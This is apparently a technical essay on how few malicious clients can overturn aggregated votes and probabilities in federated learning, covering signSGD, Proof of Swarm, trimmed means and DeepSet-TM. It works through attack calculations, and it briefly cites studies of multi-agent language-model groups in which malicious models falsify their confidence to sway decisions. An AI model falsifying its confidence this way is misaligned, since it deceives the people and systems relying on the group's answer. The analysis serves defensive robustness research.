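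Joo and colleagues assume that different organisations run the edge servers and don't trust each other. Their protocol hides each edge server's report by splitting it into pieces, or shares, which the edge servers hold between them and forward to the cloud. An edge server can equivocate here by handing out shares that don't fit together. With $Q$ edge servers, of which at most $t$ are malicious, the cloud can recover a properly shared report despite $e$ false and $s$ missing shares if

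$$2e + s \leq Q - t - 1 .$$

If all $t$ malicious servers forward false shares and none are missing, this requires $Q \geq 3t+1$, the same one-third limit as in the Byzantine generals problem. Joo and colleagues also allow for $t$ honest servers that drop out, which raises the requirement to $Q \geq 4t+1$. Under that requirement, ten edge servers can tolerate two malicious ones, but four can't tolerate any.

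Joo and colleagues simulated equivocation with ten edge servers of three devices each, which jointly trained a model to recognise human activities from motion sensors. With one or two equivocating servers, the model reached 91.6% accuracy, the same as without an attack. With three, the system detected the inconsistency and abandoned every round, so the model hardly learned anything and ended at 18.9%, close to guessing among six activities. Three of the ten servers could thus stop the training without controlling its result. The researchers propose identifying and excluding such servers, but their experiments don't include this step.

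### Weighted votes and declared weights

Federated learning usually gives clients with more data more influence. In the standard average, as Valadi and colleagues write it, a client's weight is its share of the participating clients' training examples. If a vote uses the same weights, an attacker needs a majority of the weight to beat unanimous honest clients, and very few clients may hold that much. If one of five hospitals holds 60,000 of the group's 100,000 records, an attacker who compromises that hospital decides every vote.

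The weights are even less reliable if clients declare how many examples they have. The server never sees the examples, so it cannot check the number, and a single client can give itself any weight. Suppose 99 honest clients with 100 examples each vote for the same class, which gives it a weight of 9,900. One malicious client that claims to have 10,000 examples outvotes them all.

A cap on the weights restores some of it. If each honest client has a weight of 1 and nobody may claim more than $c$, colluders who all claim the maximum beat unanimous honest clients once their share of the group exceeds

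$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+c} .$$

An attacker needs half the clients to control the vote when all weights are equal, but only 9.1% if each client it controls claims the maximum weight and that cap is ten times the honest weight. A cap high enough to accommodate a few large honest clients therefore also lets every dishonest client claim more weight.

Joo and colleagues calculate how much damage false reports can do when the weights are genuine. In their system, edge server $q$ reports $+1$ or $-1$ with a weight $D_q$, which in their experiments is its number of devices. The cloud adds up the weighted reports and takes the sign of the total, $Z$. A server that reports the opposite of its group's real majority changes $Z$ by $2D_q$. If $t$ servers do so and the largest weight is $D_{\max}$, they can reverse the result only if

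$$|Z_{\text{honest}}| < 2tD_{\max} .$$

The protocol can't detect false reports, because a false vote that has been shared correctly looks like any other. Joo and colleagues accept this, arguing that such reports reverse the result only near a tie.

In a small system, a wide range of totals counts as "near a tie". With ten edge servers of three devices each and two dishonest servers, the bound is $2 \times 2 \times 3 = 12$, while the largest possible total is 30. If six groups favour $+1$ and four favour $-1$, $Z$ is 6, and two dishonest servers can turn the six-to-four result into four to six. They can do this even when the devices themselves are far from a tie. If all devices in the six groups and one device in each of the other four vote $+1$, the devices favour $+1$ by 22 votes to 8.

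The bound also assumes that a dishonest server reports $+1$ or $-1$ with its true weight. Joo and colleagues describe a test of whether the shares of a report fit together, but no test of whether the value inside is allowed. The cloud can't see this value because the protocol hides it. On that description, a server with three devices could enter $-30$ instead of $-3$. If eight of the ten groups favour $+1$, $Z$ is 18, and the server for one of those eight groups could reduce it to $-15$. With an allowed value, that server could change $Z$ by only 6. The hidden value thus creates the same problem as a declared weight, and a single dishonest server may be enough to reverse the result.

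When Joo and colleagues had three of the ten servers reverse their reports, accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 90.1%. Those servers used their true weights, so the experiment doesn't test inflated values. It also measures training, in which the system held a separate vote on each of 37,254 model parameters in each of 200 rounds. A model can stay accurate despite many wrong votes of that kind, but the answer to a user's single question depends on one vote.

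### Majority votes on the signs of model updates

Voting on parameters comes from research on training with many machines. In each round, each machine uses its data to estimate the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the model's error. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018) proposed in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* that machines send only the direction, plus or minus, and that the server return the majority direction for each parameter. This needs 32 times less communication than sending full numbers and limits each machine to one vote per parameter.

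Bernstein and colleagues claim that the method is robust when up to 50% of the machines are adversarial. Their proof covers "blind multiplicative adversaries", machines that multiply their own gradient estimates by numbers they must choose before seeing those estimates. These machines can exaggerate, randomise or invert their reports, but they can't take the other machines' estimates into account. The limit is one half for the same reason as for sensors that invert their own readings. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the most general kind of adversary and present it as a model of network faults.

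The 50% figure therefore doesn't cover colluders. Akoun and Meyer (2022) in *SignSGD* and Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025) in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* analysed malicious machines that know the right direction and all vote against it. Both derived the threshold for a simple two-class count, $\alpha < 1 - 1/(2p)$, where $p$ is now the probability that an honest machine finds the right direction.

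Bernstein and colleagues tested their method with seven machines that trained an image classifier, three of which inverted their signs. The model still learned, though they had to lower the learning rate to keep the training stable. The same three machines could have done more damage by colluding. If $p$ is 0.8 and errors are independent, three machines that invert their own estimates leave the majority right for 63% of parameters. Three colluders who know the right direction always cast three wrong votes, so all four honest machines must be right to outvote them. That happens for only 41% of parameters, so most parameters move in the wrong direction.

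The colluders' threshold also falls during training, because $p$ depends on how large the gradient is compared with the noise in the estimates. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the gradient is as large as its standard deviation, $p$ is 84% and the threshold is 41% of the machines. If the gradient is a tenth as large, $p$ is 54% and the threshold is 7%. When Bernstein and colleagues measured the ratio of gradient to noise in an image classifier, it had fallen below about 1.15 for every parameter by roughly the fortieth pass through the data and stayed there. Near the end of training the gradient approaches zero, so a small group of colluders can keep the model from settling even if it could not have stopped the early progress. The threshold drops faster as $p$ gets close to one half, although Mengoli and colleagues call the relation linear. It falls by 6 percentage points when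 $p$ goes from 1 to 0.9, and by 17 when $p$ goes from 0.6 to 0.5.

Akoun and Meyer tested colluders on a model that reads handwritten digits. The basic method became less accurate when colluders made up more than 30% of the machines. A version with momentum, in which each machine votes on a running average of its recent gradients, stayed about as accurate as ordinary training even when nearly 50% of the machines colluded. Averaging reduces noise, which should raise $p$ and would explain the difference. But the colluders tried to tie each vote, leaving the parameter unchanged, even when they had enough votes to reverse the outcome. The momentum result may therefore be too optimistic.

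Sohn, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Election Coding for Distributed Learning*, protect the vote by giving the same data to several machines. They divide the data into as many parts as there are machines, and each machine reports the majority direction among the parts it holds. In their design for five machines and one false report, three machines hold all five parts, one holds a single part, and one holds three of the other four. The three machines with all the data always find the overall majority. At most one of the other two can be wrong, because both would be wrong only if three parts were in the minority, and at most two can be. With the false report, at most two of the five votes are wrong, so the right direction still wins.

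Designs of this kind can handle any number of false reports below $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$, whether or not the attacker coordinates them. When Sohn and colleagues had two of five machines send inverted signs, an image classifier trained with the extra copies reached 88% accuracy, while one trained without them never reached 60%. Two of five is within the 50% that Bernstein and colleagues claim a vote can tolerate, but their theorem only guarantees that training converges eventually, and one term in its error bound grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\alpha)$, which is five when $\alpha$ is 40%.

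Election coding can't be applied directly to federated clients. Sohn and colleagues assume that the attacker alters messages on their way to the server and that the machines are trustworthy. Their method also requires machines to hold copies of each other's data, and in the design for five machines, three hold all of it. Hospitals use federated learning largely because they can't share their records in this way.

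## False confidence scores

Counting labels gives a client that is almost certain the same weight as one that is nearly guessing. Suppose three clients report class A with probability 0.51, two report class B with probability 0.99, and there are no other classes. A wins the count by three votes to two, but B has the higher average probability, 0.69 against 0.31. If the scores are honest and accurate, B is the better answer. Raza and colleagues argue for using confidence because they consider a group that agrees with high confidence more reliable than an equally large group with low confidence. They also want a way to settle ties, which happen easily when a few clients choose among several classes.

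Each client computes its own confidence score, and the others cannot check it, so a lying client can set its own weight in the vote. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) calls the same kind of lie about the amount of training data a "weight attack". Confidence is even harder to verify than the amount of data. An auditor could count a hospital's records, but an honest model may well report a probability of 1 for a signal, so even the maximum score does not prove that a client lied.

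*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) tested a protocol called CP-WBFT, in which language models weight each other's answers by self-reported confidence. Its performance fell rapidly in every network layout and on every benchmark when malicious models falsified their confidence.

### How Proof of Swarm uses confidence

The procedure that Raza and colleagues propose for the heart monitors works as follows.

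1. Each device broadcasts the class its model considers most probable, along with that probability.
2. The devices count the votes, and the class with the most votes takes the lead. If several classes tie, the devices add up the probabilities that each class's supporters reported, and the class with the highest sum leads. If the sums are also equal, the tied classes lead together.
3. Each device that voted for a class not in the lead moves to the next most probable class in its own scores and broadcasts that class and its probability. A device that has used up all classes starts again with its first choice.
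4. The devices repeat the count and the moves until all of them support a leading class. They can stop as soon as one class has a majority, because its supporters no longer move.

Confidence scores matter less here than the argument for using them suggests, because they decide only ties and the order in which a device changes its vote. The number of votes always comes first, so three devices with confidence 0.51 would still beat two with 0.99.

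Raza and colleagues state that $K$ classes take at most $K(K-1)$ rounds, which is 20 for five classes. Their proof shows only that the leading class gains at least one more vote within that many rounds, and full agreement may require several more votes. The proof also assumes that every device keeps its scores fixed and moves when outvoted, but the procedure doesn't check either assumption.

### One false report among five

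Raza and colleagues illustrate ties with a second signal, for which the five devices have these scores.

| Class | Device 1 | Device 2 | Device 3 | Device 4 | Device 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| V | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Q | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| F | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| S | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

If all five devices are honest, N leads the first round with two votes. Devices 3 and 4 then move to F and device 5 moves to V, so N and F have two votes each. F wins the tie because its supporters reported a total confidence of 0.8 and N's reported 0.7. In the third round, devices 1 and 5 also move to F, which now has four votes and wins, although it was no device's first choice.

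Now suppose an attacker controls device 5 and makes it report V with probability 1. Raza and colleagues didn't consider this attack; the following calculation applies their rules to their table. The numbers in brackets are the sums that decide ties.

| Round | All five devices honest | Device 5 reports V with probability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N 2, V 1, Q 1, S 1: N leads | V 2 (1.5), N 2 (0.7), Q 1: V leads |
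| 2 | F 2 (0.8), N 2 (0.7), V 1: F leads | V 2 (1.5), F 2 (0.7), Q 1: V leads |
| 3 | F 4, Q 1: F wins | V 3, N 1, F or S 1: V wins |

In the attack, device 3 honestly votes for V from the start, and device 5, which is compromised, gives V a second vote. Devices 1, 2 and 4 move after the first round. Devices 1 and 4 both choose F, which ties with V, but V wins the tie because it has higher confidence, so all three move again. Device 1 has already tried N and F, so it votes for V next, though it gives V a probability of only 0.1. V now has a majority, so it doesn't matter that device 2 chooses at random between F and S, which it considers equally likely. One compromised device out of five has decided the result, and it had to send only one false report because V led in every round.

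In a single count of labels, device 5 could have produced at most a tie between N and V. Under Proof of Swarm, V wins, partly because each further round makes honest devices choose classes they consider less likely.

Device 5 can make V win with its honest score, just by reporting its second choice as its first. V wins both ties if it gets any probability above 0.2 from device 5, and device 5's honest score for V is 0.3. To make Q win, device 5 also needs a false score. Its honest score of 0.1 would bring Q to 0.6, which loses the first tie to N's 0.7. With a false score of 1, Q wins that tie, device 2 moves to Q, and Q has a majority in the second round. Device 5 can also make N win immediately by giving it a third vote. Making S win takes more effort, because device 5 has to report V in the first round, Q in the second and S from the third on, each with probability 1. The honest devices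 then have to keep moving, and S has a majority by the fifth round at the latest. Abandoning a leading class breaks the rules, but nothing in the procedure prevents device 5 from doing it.

The attacker doesn't need device 5, because any of the five devices could have made V win on its own. Device 1 or device 2 would take a vote from N and give V the lead outright. Device 4, whose honest score for V is zero, would have to lie about its confidence to win the first tie. Device 3 already votes for V and would only have to keep that vote when N takes the lead. On the first signal that Raza and colleagues describe, where N wins if every device is honest, the extra rounds don't prevent an attack. If device 1 reports V with probability 1, V leads from the first round and has a majority by the fourth at the latest.

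The scores that Raza and colleagues give for devices 1 and 2 add up to 0.8 and 0.9 instead of 1. Scaling each device's scores to add up to 1 would change even the honest result. N would win the second-round tie by 0.83 to 0.80, and the group would settle on N. The attack would still work, but device 5 would have to exaggerate its score for V slightly.

These results contradict the claim that an attacker always needs a majority, but they don't show how often one device is enough. Raza and colleagues constructed the example to illustrate a tie, and the honest devices in it are about as divided as five devices can be. On most of their 1,000 test signals all five devices agreed, and a single false report would have been outvoted four to one. But they also report that the group was right on 89% of the signals and its weakest device on only 84%, so that device must have disagreed with the group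 on at least about 5% of them. How many of those decisions a single compromised device could have reversed depends on the scores, which can't be worked out from the accuracy figures.

### Averaged probabilities

Many systems collect full reports and average the probabilities for each class. Suppose the honest clients give the true class an average probability that is $m$ higher than the one they give the attacker's target. If a fraction $\alpha$ of all clients colludes, its members do best to report probability 1 for the target and 0 for everything else. The honest clients then contribute $(1-\alpha)m$ to the true class's lead and the colluders take away $\alpha$. The target wins when

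$$\alpha > (1-\alpha)m, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \alpha > \frac{m}{1+m} .$$

| Average honest margin $m$ | Share the colluders must exceed | Colluders needed among 17 clients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23.1% | 4 |
| 0.6 | 37.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 50% | 9 |

Dhasade and colleagues used four malicious clients out of 17 in most of their experiments. If the 13 honest clients each favor the true class by a margin of 0.3, they give it a total lead of 3.9, which the four colluders overcome with a total of 4. The colluders need a majority only when every honest client is completely certain of the true class.

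In an example from Roux and colleagues, there are four honest clients and three malicious ones, and each malicious client puts probability 1 on the class that the honest clients consider least likely. By the formula, the three malicious clients succeed whenever the honest margin over that class is below 0.75. Roux and colleagues chose the least likely class because it does the most damage to a model in training, but the runner-up would be an easier target on a single question.

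On the second heart signal, the four other devices favour F over V by an average of 0.1375, so the threshold is 12%. Device 5 alone is 20% of the group, and if it reports V with probability 1, V wins by 0.34 to 0.25. It has to overstate its confidence to change the result, because if it only swapped its scores for V and S, to make V its first choice, F would still win by 0.29 to 0.22.

The threshold has the same form as the one for a simple count with several classes, because a count is also an average, in which each client reports probability 1 for its chosen class and 0 for the others. Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998), in *On Combining Classifiers*, call converting probabilities to this form "hardening". It can change the margin a great deal. Suppose 100 honest clients all report 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Their labels are unanimous, so an attacker who wants B needs 101 fake clients to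 win a count. But the average margin is only 0.2, so 21 fake clients that report 1 for B can win the average. Each honest client adds 0.2 to A's total lead, while each fake client subtracts 1, which is five times as much.

Averaging probabilities can also make an attack harder. If 55 honest clients report A with probability 0.95 and 45 report B with probability 0.55, A leads by ten votes, and 11 fake clients can overturn the result. The average probabilities are 0.725 for A and 0.275 for B, and overturning that lead takes 46 fake clients. Averaging therefore helps when models are more confident in their correct predictions than in their wrong ones, but it reduces the influence of a group whose members agree with low confidence.

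These numbers assume that the attacker adds fake clients or compromises genuine ones at random. An attacker who can pick the most confident supporters of the true class needs fewer, because replacing a report of 1 for that class with a report of 1 for the target cuts the true class's total lead by 2. If 17 genuine clients have an average margin of 0.3, their total lead is 5.1, and compromising three such supporters reverses it. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) derives the corresponding limit for yes-or-no decisions. If honest reports average $\tfrac12 + \gamma$ in favour of one answer, the decision can change once the corrupted share exceeds $\gamma$, which is half the margin. The paper concludes that there is no single share an adversary must control, and that tipping an ambiguous decision is different from holding a majority.

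### Rules that a single client can control

Averaging protects a group only because no probability can exceed 1. A classifier first computes an unbounded raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

If clients send logits and the server averages them, one client can outweigh any number of others by sending a large enough value, just as it can with model parameters. Giving that client a small weight doesn't help, because it can divide the value it would otherwise have sent by that weight, as *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) explains, following a 2017 proof by Blanchard and colleagues. In classification, the client doesn't need to know what the others sent, since any value larger than the honest clients' plausible lead makes the target class win.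 Dhasade and colleagues found that COPUR, an earlier defence that works on logits, was highly sensitive to the size of its inputs for this reason.

Multiplying probabilities has the same weakness, even though each one lies between 0 and 1. Kittler and colleagues derive the product rule by assuming that the classifiers use independent evidence. They call the rule severe because one classifier can rule out a class by giving it a probability close to zero. In 1998, van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues described the rule as more sensitive to "objection" than to "support", since a small change near zero affects a product more than the same change near one.

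On the second heart signal, F wins with a product of 0.00144 because every other class has a zero from at least one device. If device 5 reports 0 for F and 1 for N, F's product drops to zero and N wins with 0.0012. Device 5 can't make V win under this rule, because device 4 has given V a zero. But the conversion from logits never produces an exact zero, except through rounding, so in practice honest models would rarely rule out a class. A single dishonest device could then make any class win by giving all the others a small enough probability.

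Averaging logits and multiplying probabilities always select the same class, because the logarithm of a probability is the logit minus a number that is the same for all of a client's classes. A reported probability near zero in the product corresponds to a very large negative number in the sum.

Other rules are vulnerable because they don't require the winning answer to have a minimum number of supporters. *Persuasion from Within* (2026), which studies attacks on groups of language models, describes a rule that groups clients by answer and selects the answer whose supporters have the highest mean confidence. If 99 clients report A with probability 0.95 and one reports B with probability 1, B wins.

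The next table compares these rules for the same group of 100 honest clients that all report 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The attacker wants B to win.

| Aggregation rule | Fake clients needed |
|---|---|
| Count of labels | 101 |
| Labels weighted by the confidence reported for them | 61 |
| Average of probabilities | 21 |
| Product of probabilities, with a minimum of 0.01 for each class | 9 |
| Product of probabilities, with no minimum | 1 |
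| Average of logits | 1 |
| Highest mean confidence among an answer's supporters | 1 |

When the server multiplies the scores, each honest client makes A 1.5 times as likely as B, so 100 of them make it $1.5^{100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{17}$, times as likely. A single client can outweigh them all by reporting $10^{-18}$ for A and the rest for B. If the server raises any score below 0.01 to 0.01, each liar can shift the ratio by a factor of at most 99. The attacker then needs nine liars, which is still fewer than it would need if the server averaged the scores.

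Kittler and colleagues compared ways of combining honest classifiers and found that adding their probabilities gave better results than multiplying them. They attributed this to the sum's lower sensitivity to estimation errors. They didn't consider deliberate lies, but multiplication amplifies small errors near zero, which also gives a liar more influence.

### What a count of labels discards

A system can prevent false confidence scores by collecting only labels from clients. Each malicious client then gets only one vote, but the system also loses any benefit from honest clients' scores.

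How much confidence scores contribute varies. Kittler and colleagues found that adding probabilities also beat a majority vote. Raza and colleagues compared their procedure with the individual models and the jointly trained model, but not with a plain count of votes, so their 89% result doesn't show whether using confidence scores made a difference.

The evidence from language models is mixed. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled 16 answers to each question from a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, on eight classification tasks. Weighting the answers by the model's stated confidence gave better results than an unweighted vote, and scores from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels. The researchers present the result as an illustration and advise testing the weighting in each setting before using it.

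*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) found no benefit from weighting votes by confidence in a council of several language models. The models stated an average confidence of about 0.83 but were right only 73% of the time. A confidence-weighted vote was right on 73.2% of questions, compared with 73.4% for a plain vote. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) reports an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which weighting helped slightly, but only after they corrected the scores for the models' general overconfidence.

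Such a correction doesn't stop a liar because it relies on each client's past scores, and a malicious client can report honestly while the operator measures them and lie afterwards. A coarse scale limits the damage, as a cap on declared weights does. The three verbal levels carried weights of 3, 2 and 1, so even if all honest clients agree on an answer at the lowest level, colluders who claim the highest need more than 25% of the group to overrule them. With scores from 1 to 10, that threshold falls to 9.1%. The finer scale was more accurate in the experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, so using a coarser one to limit liars' influence also loses useful information.

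A plain count can reduce accuracy more when clients have different data than when they are copies of one language model. Suppose two of five hospitals have seen a rare heart rhythm and report it with probability 0.9, leaving 0.05 for N. The other three have never seen it, so they give N 0.5 and the rare rhythm 0.1. A count gives N, by three votes to two, even without an attacker. Averaging the probabilities gives the right answer, by 0.42 to 0.32. But if an attacker compromises one of the three inexperienced hospitals and makes it report N with probability 1, N wins the average by 0.42 to 0.40. Asking only for labels would stop that hospital from exaggerating its confidence, but the group would then misread the rhythm every time.

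## Tests in which clients sent false predictions

For a single question, a formula such as $m/(1+m)$ gives the share of clients an attacker needs. How often a minority succeeds in practice depends on the margins among honest clients, which have to be measured in experiments. Three studies measured the effect of false predictions: one with classifiers that answer live questions, one with classifiers whose predictions train a shared model, and one with groups of language models. In all three, the researchers simulated the malicious clients.

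### The worst case for each question

Dhasade and colleagues define the problem for live questions as follows. Each of $n$ clients answers a question $x$ with a list of probabilities, and an attacker may replace up to $f$ of these reports with any other lists of probabilities, where $f < n/2$. Let $\Gamma_f(x)$ contain every set of reports that can result. An aggregation rule $\psi$ turns the reports into one class, and its robust risk is

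$$R_{\text{adv}}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z \in \Gamma_f(x)} \mathbb{1}\{\psi(z) \neq y\}\Big] .$$

The part in brackets equals 1 if some choice of clients and false reports makes the group miss the true class $y$, and 0 otherwise. The risk is the share of questions that an attacker with $f$ clients can make the group get wrong, including those it would get wrong anyway. The attacker may pick different clients for each question, so the test assumes a stronger attacker than a consortium would face if the same two hospitals were compromised all year.

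A simple precaution is to replace the mean with an average that ignores extreme reports. For each class, the trimmed mean drops the $f$ highest and the $f$ lowest probabilities and averages the rest, while the median takes the middle value. Suppose 13 honest clients report 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and four colluders report 1 for B. Under the plain mean, B wins 0.54 to 0.46. With $f = 4$, the trimmed mean discards the four false reports along with four honest ones, so A wins 0.6 to 0.4.

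Trimming works less well when the honest clients disagree. If eight of the 13 report 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the other five report the reverse, A leads the honest average by 0.59 to 0.41. The colluders then add four reports of 0 for A. Trimming removes those four reports, but also four of the eight reports of 0.9, and B wins by 0.54 to 0.46.

Robust averages of this kind are guaranteed to stay close to the honest average, but a close average can still give a different winner. In the earlier example from Dhasade and colleagues, the average scores are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so a tiny shift is enough to change the winner. Three honest clients produce those averages if one is certain of the first class, another is certain of the second, and the third reports $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12 - 3\varepsilon$ and $3\varepsilon$.

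The researchers' first theorem therefore takes the margin into account. Let $M(x)$ be the lead of the top class over the runner-up when all $n$ clients report honestly and the server averages the reports. Let $\sigma_x$ measure the disagreement among the honest models, as the standard deviation of their probabilities for the class on which they differ most. The share of questions on which the attacker can make the trimmed mean depart from the honest average's answer is at most the share for which

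$$\frac{M(x)}{\sigma_x} < \frac{2\sqrt{6fn}}{n-2f} + 2\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}} .$$

An attack can succeed only where the lead is small compared with the disagreement among honest models, and the lead needed for safety grows with the share of corrupted reports. For 17 clients, the right-hand side is 1.8 with one malicious client, 5.6 with four and 59 with eight. If all honest models give identical reports, $\sigma_x$ is zero and even a tiny lead is safe.

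The bound is very conservative. Suppose 16 of 17 honest models are certain of A and one is certain of B. Then $\sigma_x$ is 0.235, and with four malicious clients the theorem requires a lead of 1.3, although no lead can exceed 1. Yet four malicious clients can't reverse this decision, because at least 12 clients would still report A and the trimmed mean for A would be 0.89. So the theorem is more useful for identifying what makes a group vulnerable than for calculating how many clients an attacker needs. Dhasade and colleagues tested its prediction by varying how evenly they split the training data among the clients, and the error rate under attack fell as the ratio of lead to disagreement rose.

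### An aggregator trained against false reports

Dhasade and colleagues also replaced the fixed rule with a small neural network, which they call DeepSet-TM. One part of the network, $\rho$, converts each client's report into a list of numbers. The server averages these lists, and a second part, $\mu$, converts the average into a probability for each class:

$$\phi(z) = \mu\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho(z_i)\right) .$$

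Every report passes through the same $\rho$, so it makes no difference which client sent which report. The network therefore needs much less training, because it doesn't have to be trained on the same false reports from every arrangement of clients.

To train the network, the server needs labelled examples and the clients' honest predictions for them. For each example, it chooses up to $f$ clients at random and replaces their reports with false ones, which it adjusts over 50 steps to cause the largest error it can find. It repeats this with other choices of clients and trains the network to give the right answer despite the worst result. There are 3,213 ways to choose one to four of 17 clients, and the researchers sampled 300. After training, a trimmed mean replaces the plain average between $\rho$ and $\mu$, hence the "TM" in the name.

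Training took about an hour and a half instead of one to three minutes, which Dhasade and colleagues consider acceptable for a group of organisations that only has to do it once. The other requirements may be harder to meet. The server held 10% of all training data, which hospitals that don't share their records might not be able to provide. The server must also assume a maximum number of malicious clients in advance, and a client that is already malicious could send false predictions during training too.

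### Four malicious clients out of 17

In the main experiments, 17 clients held unevenly distributed data, and four of them were malicious. The clients sorted small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10) or 100 (CIFAR-100), and news articles by topic (AG-News). The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the group classified correctly under each attack.

| What the four malicious clients report | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | DeepSet-TM |
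|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each inverts its own scores | 65.4 | 56.7 | 63.3 | 67.6 |
| Each names the likeliest wrong class in its own scores | 59.8 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| All name the class the group finds least likely | 58.7 | 53.8 | 62.5 | 61.0 |
| All name the class least similar to the group's answer | 55.6 | 52.3 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| All name the likeliest wrong class in the group's result | 42.7 | 49.3 | 44.8 | 51.4 |
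| A joint search finds the most damaging reports | 24.6 | 27.8 | 27.2 | 48.2 |

Without an attack, DeepSet-TM classified 70.5% of these images correctly. An earlier aggregator that Dhasade and colleagues found far easier to attack reached 74.1%, so training against false reports seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. On the other two tasks, DeepSet-TM scored 79.6% (CIFAR-100) and 86.2% (AG-News) without an attack.

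These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that an attacker needs a majority. On CIFAR-100, the plain mean was right on 80.0% of images without an attack and on 39% under the joint search, so four of the 17 clients reversed about half of the group's correct answers. By the $m/(1+m)$ formula, four colluders can only overturn leads below 0.31, so the right class must have led by less than that on roughly 40% of the images. But this attack aimed for any wrong answer. When the four clients instead aimed for the class that the group rated least likely, the mean was still right on 66.6% of the images.

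The plain mean scored lower when the malicious clients coordinated. On CIFAR-10, it scored 59.8% when each malicious client named the most likely wrong class in its own scores, and 42.7% when all four named the same class, taken from the group's uncorrupted result. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 72.8% and 56.0%. The coordinated clients also had better information about which wrong class was closest to winning, so agreement alone may account for only part of the difference.

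In another test, the four malicious clients each used a different attack from the table, excluding the joint search and the attack based on each client's own runner-up. The plain mean then scored 73.1% on CIFAR-100. Three of these four attacks did more damage when all the malicious clients used the same one, with scores between 56.0% and 66.6%, while the attack that inverted the scores did less. This fits the earlier calculation that malicious clients waste votes if they don't agree on a target.

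Against a plain mean, four colluders can't do better than to report probability 1 for the wrong class with the most honest support. The attack in the second-to-last row of the table differs from this only when the group's uncorrupted result points to a different class than the 13 honest reports do. The joint search still lowered accuracy by another 18 percentage points, more than one would expect from such a small difference. The 42.7% may therefore understate what simple agreement on a well-chosen class can achieve.

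### How much better the trained aggregator is

DeepSet-TM beat the best averaging rule by 20.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 4.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.2 on AG-News when judged by the worst of the six attacks. Most of this advantage comes from the joint search, and DeepSet-TM had trained against the same kind of search. For this reason, Dhasade and colleagues leave the search out when they compare versions of their network with and without this training. Without the search, the advantages in the main comparison fall to 2.1, 1.4 and 3.4 points. The 2.1-point advantage on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs.

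The "worst case" in these experiments is also only the worst of six attacks, whereas the formal definition covers every possible set of false reports. On AG-News, DeepSet-TM was right 83.2% of the time under the joint search but only 77.5% of the time when all four clients named the class least similar to the group's answer. The search could have found those same reports, so it evidently missed the most damaging ones, and giving it up to three times as many steps didn't help. An attack designed specifically for DeepSet-TM might push its accuracy below 77.5%.

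Accuracy depended heavily on the number of malicious clients and on how the data was distributed. With three malicious clients instead of four, the plain mean's worst accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 24.6% to 35.8%, and DeepSet-TM's from 48.2% to 53.9%. When the researchers distributed the data more unevenly, four malicious clients brought the mean down to 13.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and DeepSet-TM to 43.0%. Hospitals with very different patients would resemble this uneven case more than hospitals with similar patients would.

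### False labels for a shared dataset

In federated distillation, false predictions affect the answers only after a server has trained a model on them. Roux and colleagues tested this with 20 clients, dividing the training data evenly among them. In each of ten rounds, the server averaged the clients' predictions for a shared set of unlabelled images and trained a new model on the averages. With honest clients, the final model correctly classified 80.2% of test images from CINIC-10, a dataset with ten classes.

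In ordinary federated learning, the averaged model collapsed when only 10% of the clients sent random numbers in place of model parameters. In distillation, when nine of the 20 clients agreed on a random label for each image, accuracy fell only to 76.9%.

The difference arises because predictions, unlike parameters, can't be arbitrarily large. A server trains its model by following the gradient, the direction in which the error changes fastest. If a share $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious, Roux and colleagues show that their predictions change this gradient by at most

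$$C\alpha\,\lVert \bar{Y}_H - \bar{Y}_B \rVert \;\leq\; \sqrt{2}\,C\alpha ,$$

where $\bar{Y}_H$ and $\bar{Y}_B$ are the average honest and malicious predictions, and $C$ depends on the model and the images but not on the labels. Training settles where the gradient is close to zero, so a model that settles on the corrupted labels is also close to settling on the honest ones. But the result concerns the gradient and not the accuracy, and a model can nearly settle on the honest labels while it still makes many mistakes.

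Roux and colleagues designed two attacks that still do damage under the limit. In the first, the nine malicious clients gave probability 1 to the class that the honest clients considered least likely, which reduced accuracy to 54.6%. In the second, they chose the class least similar to the honest clients' answer, such as "dog" when that answer was "ship", which reduced accuracy to 45.9%.

The random labels probably did so little harm because they form no pattern across images. Agreement among the malicious clients can't explain it, since nine clients agree on a label for each image in all three attacks. Suppose the honest clients give "ship" a probability of 0.8 for every image of a ship. If the malicious clients spread their labels for ships over all ten classes, the server learns to give "ship" about 0.49 and "dog" less than 0.07. If they label every ship "dog", the average is 0.44 for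 "ship" and at least 0.45 for "dog", so the server learns to classify ships as dogs.

The result for random labels therefore shouldn't reassure anyone who runs a live vote. A vote on a single question has no other images to cancel out the false label, and nine of 20 clients can make any wrong class win unless the correct class leads it by more than 0.82 in the honest clients' average prediction.

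### Running weights

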